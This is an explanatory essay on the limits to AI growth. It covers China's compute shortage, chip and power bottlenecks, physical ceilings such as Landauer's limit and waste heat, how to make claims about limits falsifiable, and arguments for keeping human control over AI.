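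Huawei can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or under 4%. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has been using foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled in. If it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

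Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect on a single data centre. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the site could hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the roofs, then estimated how much power the buildings could use and how many chips would fill them. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

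Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts, or 18% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. Abundant electricity only partly makes up for weaker chips, because a developer also has to obtain far more of them. About a quarter of the server racks in the wider Horinger district are reportedly empty, which could reflect the chip shortage, though new data centres often take time to fill.

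*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) cites a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. This may be a much larger achievement than Horinger. Cottier and Bye looked in depth at several of China's largest sites and found only two others that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. Either their search missed Z.ai's site or most of the site is not yet running.

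The shortage has set back Chinese models much less than it has Chinese compute. The best open-weight models, which have downloadable weights, are Chinese. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind on those tasks. The two studies measured different things, so the higher figure does not show that the gap is widening.

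If capability depended only on compute, and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about two years behind. The measured gap is about four to eight months. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and they can study American models and published research. A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much one company can gather for a single training run.

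The controls may do more damage now that the United States has restricted access to rented chips. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited by the Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's own forecast, and it may not lose all access, but such a delay would be a real slowdown at a leading developer.

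Chinese chips may soften the effect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But that claim covers only running a finished model. Training a frontier model is a harder test of Huawei's hardware and software because tens of thousands of chips must constantly exchange data.

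US export controls make chips scarce, but they are also a limit set by policy, which Washington could relax at any time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against relaxing them. It calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

China's experience probably understates how much a worldwide chip shortage would slow AI. A developer who is short of chips can learn from a leader who has plenty, but if every developer ran short, there would be no such leader.

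### A delay or a lower level?

Chip supply and electricity both seem to limit AI development at present, although Morales describes power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck. Memory and packaging limit how many chips exist, and buyers have paid ten times the old price for memory. Grid connections and power equipment limit where and when developers can switch the chips on, and some developers are willing to pay for far more generators than they need to avoid the wait. Some of the extra chips made possible by a new memory factory would therefore have to wait for electricity, which would reduce the factory's benefit. Land and water limit development at particular sites, but neither seems to limit it worldwide yet.

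Users would buy more AI if it were available. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This makes it more likely that supply is holding AI back.

Suppose a shortage delays every data centre by two years, while compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. On any given date, the world would have less than a sixth of the compute it would have had without the shortage. It would reach that higher level two years later, and the delay would not lower the level at which growth eventually stops. Those two years might be very valuable to someone who wants time to prepare for powerful AI, but they would do little for someone who wants AI to use fewer resources permanently.

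A bottleneck can lower the final level if something else ends the growth before the bottleneck clears. For example, chips lose value while they wait for power, so a long delay makes it harder for investors to recover their money, and they might stop paying for more. A shortage could also become permanent if nobody could increase the supply or find a substitute, but that looks unlikely for any of the inputs here.

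The amount of compute sold each quarter was rising about sixfold a year in 2023, and its growth has since slowed. Shortages may not be the reason, because 2023 was an unusual year in which companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of chips.

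The IEA expects bottlenecks to hold back data centres in the near term. It thinks their electricity use could grow faster than its central projection after 2030, once companies have expanded factories and power supplies.

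## How far off are the limits set by physics?

The speed of light and the conservation of energy set hard limits on AI development, whereas shortages of memory chips and grid connections are bottlenecks. Shortages show up early in prices and waiting times, but researchers have to calculate where a distant physical limit lies because it doesn't yet affect either.

In Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how much room AI has left to improve. They measure it in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Their estimates are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a million-fold increase.

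### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought describes three feedback loops in which AI helps build better AI. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or use robots to manufacture more of them.

The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. It assumed that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take about 10^29. If the two are comparable, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because learning could be more efficient than it is in humans, who spend little of their time studying and whose brains evolved within the limits of biology. This gives a total of nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint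 of 12.

This estimate is the largest and the least certain. The range of four to ten orders of magnitude is a judgement, and nobody has measured how much calculation a brain does. If the brain figure were 100 times too low, the remaining room would shrink by two orders of magnitude.

Today's chips can do about 10^13 operations with one joule of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that CMOS, the standard chip technology, can become about 200 times as efficient. They added up the least energy a chip could use in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. For switching alone, they assume 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation and 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch, so their most and least optimistic limits for switching differ by a factor of about 3,300.

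The efficiency limit of CMOS is fairly close. Ho and colleagues report that chips' energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years in recent decades. A 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years at that pace, or about 15 years at 43% a year, the rate at which compute per megawatt has been rising at the largest data centres.

A different technology could go further, up to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

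E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule pays for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures. When a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer, it loses eight bits, and Forethought allows two more for the steps in between. Ten erasures per operation gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times today's level.

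Even Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. A computer that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 has erased information, because it cannot recover the original numbers. If it also keeps the 3, it can work backwards, so it has erased nothing. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), physicists know of no minimum energy for such reversible computing, although it needs special circuits. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their analysis because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially.

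Forethought bases its limit on chip production on how much energy could go to AI chips. At the time of its estimate, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, which together would allow a 300,000-fold increase in energy for AI chips. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billion-fold increase.

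| Feedback loop | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 (range 9 to 15) | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip design, current technology | About 2 | Energy used by transistors and wires |
| Chip design, near Landauer's limit | About 6 | Heat from erasing bits |
| Chip production, energy from Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity, and solar power |
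| Chip production, all the sun's energy | About 14 | The sun's total output |

Software alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip design together by 18, and all three loops by 23 on Earth or 32 with all the sun's energy. These estimates come from a self-described "rough research note" that sets aside human constraints such as regulation. According to the note, diminishing returns could also slow progress long before any physical limit. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give only about a 60% chance that a software feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into a shorter period.

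Adding effective compute may also stop making AI more capable. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much recent progress has come from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Performance might level off on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited compute.

### Waste heat and the 67-year calculation

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. If energy use kept growing, the heat would eventually warm the planet noticeably, even if nobody emitted any greenhouse gases.

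Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when this heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. The Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), and humanity uses 633 exajoules of energy. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the planet would radiate about 4.6 times as much heat at 100 °C as it does now. To sustain that temperature, people would have to release about 3.6 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, or roughly 22,000 times current energy use.

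If energy use grows exponentially at a rate *r*, the time to reach any such level is

t = k / r

where *k* is the natural logarithm of the remaining headroom. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. With *r* at 0.15, or roughly 15% a year, the time is 10 / 0.15, or 67 years. With *r* at 0.03 it is 333 years.

Because the time to reach the limit depends on the logarithm of the headroom, ten times as much headroom would add only 15 years at the faster rate. The growth rate matters much more, and the calculation's use of it is seriously flawed. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of data centres but apply it to all the energy humanity uses. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 exajoules, which is about 0.24% of the total. If only their use grew at 15%, reaching the limit would take about 107 years.

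Growth is also unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, so the 67 years implied by constant growth are a poor forecast. Data centres can grow quickly now because they use a small part of the world's energy. Once they used most of it, the whole energy supply would have to double every 4.6 years to keep up. Between 1964 and 2024 it grew by about 2.1% a year, doubling every 32 years. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons why growth may slow first, including electricity costs, better efficiency and a shortage of training data.

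The calculation is too generous in one respect. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C. With a limit of 3 °C of warming, the same method implies that energy use could grow only about 290-fold. Reaching that limit would take 38 years if all energy use grew at 15% a year, or about 78 years if only data centres' energy use did.

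The amount of warming also depends on the energy source, because fusion and fossil fuels add new heat, while sunlight would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. If people got Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in energy from fusion instead of solar power, this method implies about 27 °C of warming. Solar power largely avoids this warming, but its supply is limited. After about 60 years of 15% annual growth in energy use, humanity would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

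Moving data centres into orbit would avoid both ceilings. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, call collecting solar energy in space the obvious next step. But a computer in orbit can lose heat only by radiation. A 1-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of panels at room temperature, radiating from both sides.

### AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary

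Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose adding AI's heat to the nine planetary boundaries. They estimate that the world will cross a critical threshold in 6.5 years. The Earth is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, and they calculate that closing that gap would take 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The planet currently gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year more than it loses, and at that rate it would gain the required heat in 6.5 years.

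Almost none of that heat comes from computers. Greenhouse gases are the main cause of the imbalance, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's direct heat "currently a minor factor". All the world's data centres used about 1.75 × 10^18 joules in 2025, which is 1/12,500 of the yearly heat gain. Removing their heat would lengthen the countdown by about four and a half hours.

Zhu and Zhu also describe a future in which uncontrolled AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. AI's heat could do that only if AI used, on average over those years, ten to twenty times as much energy as humanity uses now. No power industry could build that much capacity in time.

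AI warms the planet more through carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply it than through the heat it gives off, and the existing boundary for climate change already covers that carbon dioxide. A separate boundary for AI's heat would also be hard to measure, because Zhu and Zhu want to subtract the heat that AI saves elsewhere in the economy. Such a boundary has little use today, though it might become useful if energy use grew a hundredfold.

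### Do physical ceilings make a growth explosion unlikely?

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), the philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that the world economy will start growing many times faster than it does now, partly because of physical limits. Electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient, so engineers can get at most 11% more work from the same energy. The best solar panels convert over 40% of the sunlight they receive, so even a perfect panel would be less than 2.5 times as good. Moore's law is also running out. If machines can barely improve, the economy has to grow mainly by building more of them, which is slow.

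*The future of growth* (Vinding 2017) also collects estimates of more distant limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, it would reach its theoretical maximum within 250 years. Tom Murphy, another physicist, found that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would require solar panels on all the Earth's land in under 350 years. These estimates show that current growth rates can't last. But Vinding accepts that growth could speed up before it ends, so the estimates aren't evidence against an explosion before then.

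Some of the evidence on computing is out of date. The compute used in the largest AI training runs kept growing rapidly until at least 2024, although Vinding wrote in 2021 that it did not appear to have kept growing after 2018.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think physical limits are too far away to matter this century. If AI can do most human work, they see a 1% to 10% chance that physical limits will prevent explosive growth, which they define as growth of 30% a year. Humanity uses only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. They estimate that physics would allow 10^40 operations a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for every living person.

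That number of workers would require chips far better than today's. With the best CMOS chips that Ho and colleagues think possible, 10^40 operations would take about 40% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. But a thousandth as many workers would still be more than 10,000 per person.

The usual equation for growth towards a ceiling supports Erdil and Besiroglu. In logistic growth, which Ord uses as an example, the growth rate is

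k × (1 − A/K)

where *A* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *k* here is the growth rate far below it. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. At half the ceiling, it is 50% slower. But Ord adds that growth could stall much earlier, for example because a system becomes too complex to improve.

Vinding's point about motors and pumps is harder to answer than the one about ultimate ceilings, because it concerns machines that are already near their limits. How strong it is depends on how well better thinking can make up for machines that don't improve, much as Nordhaus's reply to *The Limits to Growth* depended on substitution between inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if a quarter of tasks still needed people, and other tasks substituted poorly for those, output could rise about eightfold. If that took eight years,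 output would grow about 30% a year.

Physics could also limit how fast AI improves. Ord notes that each round of improvement takes time, from seconds for rewriting the software around a model to decades for replacing the machines that make advanced chips. Suppose each round makes AI 10% better by some measure. If a round takes a year, AI improves by 10% a year, and if it takes a month, by about 214% a year. Progress accelerates while the rounds get shorter, then settles into steady exponential growth once they can't get shorter.

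Even a distant limit would restrict how long explosive growth could last. If energy use grew as fast as output and could increase 10,000-fold before reaching the limit, growth of 30% a year would reach it in about 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the economy might one day double every 15 days, and at that rate it would reach the limit in less than seven months. Waste heat could become a problem sooner. If the energy came from fusion, the waste heat from 30% annual growth would warm the Earth by 3 °C in about 22 years.

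## Can a claim about limits be proved wrong?

Axios writes that "every exponential curve eventually flattens". Critics object that a claim like this can never be wrong, because it would be right whether AI stopped improving next month or in two centuries. It therefore doesn't help an investor decide what to buy or a legislator decide what to restrict. Even if a forecaster adds a date, they can move it each time it passes, predicting that AI will run out of data in 2024, then in 2028, then in 2035, without ever admitting a mistake.

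The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something people could observe. Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, pointed out that scientists rarely drop a theory after one failure and are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They then found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Lakatos approved of repairs that predict something new, as this one did, and considered repairs that only explain away a failure ad hoc.

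The objection succeeds against "every exponential ends". Whether it succeeds against a more specific claim depends on how the forecaster words it.

### Five parts of a testable claim

A usable claim about limits states:

1. the resource that will run short
2. the level at which it will run short
3. the date by which AI will reach that level
4. the substitutes that will fail to make up for the shortage
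5. the measure of AI progress that will then slow, and by how much

Forecasters most often leave out the list of substitutes and the measure. Without the list, they can treat any success as an exception. If they never said what they would measure, they can wait for something to slow down, such as spending or the size of models, and point to that.

A recent claim from Stanford University needs this kind of work. Its AI100 project asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises the latest findings: developers are running short of new, high-quality data for scaling (building AI with ever more data and compute), and compute for frontier models costs too much. The half about data could be rewritten like this:

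| Part | The panel's claim | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | New, high-quality data | Public text written by people |
| Level | None given | The equivalent of 300 trillion tokens, counting repeated use |
| Date | None given | The largest training dataset gets there by the end of 2028 |
| Substitutes | Expects better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over | Synthetic data, private data, video and better algorithms will not make up for the shortage |
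| Measure | None given | The length of task that agents can finish takes at least twice as long to double in 2029–2030 as in 2025–2026 |

If datasets reach that size and agents keep improving at the old pace, the rewritten claim is wrong. Nobody could defend it by pointing to synthetic data, because part of the claim is that synthetic data would not be enough. The panel would probably reject this version, since the panel expects other methods to take over from scaling. The panel's own claim is therefore about how developers will make progress, and gives little reason to expect less progress.

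Epoch AI has made a forecast that is almost specific enough to be proved wrong. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029, and says growth in compute could then slow. It also says developers could respond by using more chips at once, so compute could keep growing at the same pace without proving the forecast wrong.

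### The forecast that text would run out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They projected the size of datasets from past growth in datasets and, separately, from expected growth in compute. Both projections gave 2024 as the most likely year. The forecast could be tested because it specified a resource, how much of it would be used and by when, and it turned out to be wrong.

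The team was about right on demand. By 2024 the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, roughly the team's estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. But the team had underestimated the stock, as Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* explains. It had assumed that about half of all good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections do, which made the stock five times as large. Researchers also found that a model can train on the same text several times and learn almost as much from each pass, which in effect multiplied the stock by another two to five.

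The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) moved the most likely date to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

I don't think this repair was ad hoc. Both discoveries came from experiments that other people could repeat, and they are about the right size to explain the change. The team found that datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a stock 10 to 25 times as large lasts

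ln(10) / ln(2.4) ≈ 2.6 years to ln(25) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.7 years

longer, which moves 2024 to 2027 or 2028. The new forecast can also fail. If developers are still finding plenty of unused public text in 2033, the team will have been wrong twice, and a third date would deserve much less trust.

The team never predicted that AI would stop improving on these dates, though people often read them that way. In 2022 it estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2024 it expected researchers to find substitutes, because developers would spend far more looking for them as data became scarce.

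In January 2025, Elon Musk made the bolder claim that all human data for AI training "has been exhausted", as OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports. He was almost certainly wrong. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages search engines cover hold about 510 trillion tokens, of which 10% to 40%, or 51 to 204 trillion, are worth training on. If dataset sizes followed their trend, the largest would have held about 24 trillion tokens in 2025, roughly an eighth to a half of the usable text.

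That same month, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote that publicly available data was "no longer sufficient to drive further progress". Models have improved greatly since, so this claim was wrong too, unless it meant only that developers would also need other kinds of data, in which case it may be right.

Developers now buy a good deal of data that experts help to make. According to the Chinese newspaper report *大模型竞争进入下半场* (科技日报, 2026), revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells such datasets, rose about 18-fold in a year. In one project with an American cancer centre, specialists wrote eight rules for sorting patient records, and used 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand to check and improve the rules. The resulting model identified one type of cancer with 93% accuracy. If a program applies their rules, a few experts can help label many more records than they could by hand.

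China is another test of how much a shortage of text matters. Only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). The best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. The gap would be much larger if the supply of text in a developer's own language decided how good its models could be. Chinese developers can also train on English text.

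### Is deep learning hitting a wall?

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons, and all the leading language models use it. If the title meant that progress would soon stop, it was wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and in November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

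Marcus also argued that bigger networks alone would not reason reliably, and that developers should combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. This claim is much harder to score. Today's best systems are deep networks, but they also write and run ordinary programs, and in mathematics they use software that checks each step of a proof. Marcus can count this as a success for the combined approach, while critics can credit deep learning. The two sides could only have settled the matter if they had agreed in 2022 on what "alone" meant.

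In 2025, people again talked about AI progress hitting a wall. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT model using roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, OpenAI would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

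GPT-4.5's very large training run achieved less than a smaller run that used better methods. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, the first barrier that Bhardwaj and colleagues list. But it does little to show that AI progress has reached a limit, because the smaller run's success was also progress.

Diminishing returns are real, but nobody can test the claim that they are a barrier to AI growth. If a much cheaper model beat the pass rate that Bhardwaj and colleagues quote for a trillion-dollar model, they could reply that the figure assumed unchanged methods. They also don't say how small the returns have to become before developers stop.

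### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using several US sites at once | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
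| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency, or delay, limits training because many steps have to wait for the result of an earlier one, so past a certain point extra chips can't make a run finish sooner. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the first constraint on larger runs, followed by chips.

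The forecast is roughly on course. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train in mid-2024, and fourfold yearly growth from there gives 8 or 9 × 10^26 by autumn 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 would have needed about that much compute for its pretraining to keep to the old pattern, so the apparent end of scaling in 2025 now looks more like a pause.

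The match depends on the starting point, though. Measured from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, growth has been closer to threefold a year. A developer would need about 3.5-fold growth every year from now on to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Spending on compute is rising at about that pace, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* also points out that the figures for recent models are only estimates, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

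Epoch AI's prediction that developers would run short of electricity before chips looks doubtful. Developers are now short of both, and the tenfold rise in memory prices suggests that the chip shortage came sooner than Epoch AI expected.

The forecast has a weakness of its own, because the word "feasible" makes it hard to prove wrong. If the largest run in 2030 is a quarter of the predicted size, Epoch AI could say that developers chose not to pay for a bigger one. The forecast would clearly fail only if a developer was willing and able to pay for a run of the predicted size but couldn't get enough power or chips.

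### A believed limit and a proved one

People have often believed in a limit because nobody had found a way past it. In the mathematics of computing, the 2026 results on the Fourier transform overturned one such belief and replaced it with a proof.

The discrete Fourier transform calculates the strength of each frequency in a list of *n* measurements, such as samples of a sound. The obvious method takes about *n*² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. For a million samples, this reduces the number of operations from a trillion to about 20 million.

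For sixty years nobody found a method for computing the Fourier transform whose number of steps grew more slowly than *n* log *n*. It came to seem that none existed, but nobody had proved it. Ailon (2014), in *Tighter Fourier Transform Complexity Tradeoffs*, called a proof one of the most important open problems in theoretical computer science. Jacques Morgenstern had proved in 1973 that *n* log *n* was the minimum, but only for methods that never multiply by a number larger than one.

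Cook (2026) reports in *Faster Fourier Transform* that in October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by AI, that takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1 − ε) operations, where ε is 10^−13. For a million samples, this would save about six millionths of one operation over *n* log *n*. Cook calls the result "of absolutely no practical value, for now", but it showed that *n* log *n* was not the minimum.

On 24 November OpenAI proved where the minimum number of steps lies for computing the Fourier transform with a linear circuit. Each step in a linear circuit multiplies two available numbers by constants and adds the results. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that every such circuit needs at least a fixed multiple of *n*√(log *n*) steps, and that a circuit can come arbitrarily close to the square root of the logarithm. To prove the lower bound, OpenAI showed that any circuit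 with too few steps could be rewritten as the sum of two simple tables of numbers, and that no such sum gives the Fourier transform. A computer has checked both parts of the proof.

The old belief depended on how well people had searched, so a better searcher could overturn it. The new bound covers every linear circuit, including those nobody has thought of, but nothing else. For example, it doesn't count the time a real computer spends moving data, which usually matters more than the arithmetic. Similarly, Landauer's limit on the energy of computing holds only for computers that erase information.

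Most of the limits in the debate about AI are believed rather than proved, and beliefs about how fast numbers can be multiplied have an equally poor record. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians thought for thousands of years that the method children learn at school was the fastest, until a 23-year-old student beat it in 1960. They later settled on a limit of about *n* log *n* steps for numbers with *n* digits. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says this was "widely believed to be optimal" until OpenAI beat it in October.

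Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) suggests that people believe a bound is optimal partly because it looks neat. When the best known bound is an ugly number, they expect someone to improve it.

People can also be too confident that no limit exists. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes work that grows as *n*³. Many experts were sure that some method could bring the exponent down to almost 2, which would mean hardly more work than reading the tables. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the shock when OpenAI proved in November that the limit is exactly 9/4.

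### "AI will solve its own shortages"

Many AI developers expect AI to speed up its own progress, and some optimists conclude that it will also find a way around any shortage. If a shortage persists, they can say that AI isn't good enough yet. That makes their prediction as hard to refute as "every exponential ends", so it needs the same five parts.

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, similarly calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss dramatic futures without engaging with technical details. But Newport's own claim, that scaling up language models alone "won't be nearly enough" for superintelligence, has no date or measure either. Developers also keep changing their methods while they scale, so if superintelligence arrived in 2028, Newport could attribute it to the new methods.

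For the optimist, the fourth part of the test has to rule out other explanations. If memory becomes cheap again in 2028 because manufacturers have opened new factories, AI hasn't solved the shortage. A testable version might be that, by the end of 2028, training methods devised by AI will let developers match the best model of 2026 with 1% of its training compute. Researchers could check this by comparing training runs with and without the new methods.

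The mathematical results of 2026 are weaker evidence for the optimists than they look. AI found a better Fourier transform than people had managed in sixty years, which shows it can make discoveries about computation. But Maier calculates that for a million samples even a perfect version could save at most a factor of four or five, before counting overheads that could cancel the gain. Nobody has built such a version, and the discovery has not yet reduced anyone's need for chips.

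AI can probably help most where progress needs a new idea, such as a way for models to learn more from the same text. The long wait for a new electrical transformer is harder to shorten, since much of it is spent behind other orders at the factory. An optimist who expects AI to end the transformer shortage should say which part of the wait will get shorter, and by when.

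## Why should human control be a limit on AI?

A shortage of memory chips slows every developer, whether or not they accept that limit. But no physical law or shortage stops a company from letting an AI system run its research without supervision. Human control limits AI only as long as people choose to maintain it, so they need reasons to do so.

Keeping people in control sacrifices little while they decide better than machines do. Human control becomes a binding limit when a machine would decide faster, more cheaply or better, because people then give up those advantages by staying in charge. Anyone who argues for human control has to explain why it is worth that loss.

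### Someone has to answer for a decision

When a bank wrongly refuses a loan or a soldier shoots a civilian, the victim can demand an explanation, compensation or a trial. Putting a machine on trial would achieve little. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a system learns behaviour its makers could not have predicted. It seems unfair to blame the makers, and there may be nobody else to blame.

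Responsibility is central to Pope Leo XIV's case for human control. *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), states that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and do not know from within what love or responsibility mean. In a speech at the Vatican on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said, "Machines are tools, not persons," according to the English text reproduced in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). He warned that giving machines legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

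This argument shows that a person must answer for a system, but not that a person must make each of its decisions. The law can already make the owner of something dangerous pay for the harm it does, even if the owner was careful. A legislature could make the owners of AI systems pay on the same basis and still allow the systems to make decisions.

Leo sets a stricter requirement for decisions affecting "human life, freedom and the use of force", which must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". The English text gives a "target list" as an example, while the Italian has a list of suspects, which suggests police work as much as war. Leo fears that a person on such a list becomes a data point, and compensation afterwards does not put that right.

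Leo also urged governments meeting in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these would be legally binding, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### People must be able to refuse

Suppose an AI system wrote better laws than any parliament, and nobody could overrule it. Citizens would live under good laws, but they would not govern themselves, any more than the subjects of a kind king do. Voting would be pointless because they could not reject the system's decisions. This argument holds even if the system makes no mistakes, so developers can't answer it by building a better one.

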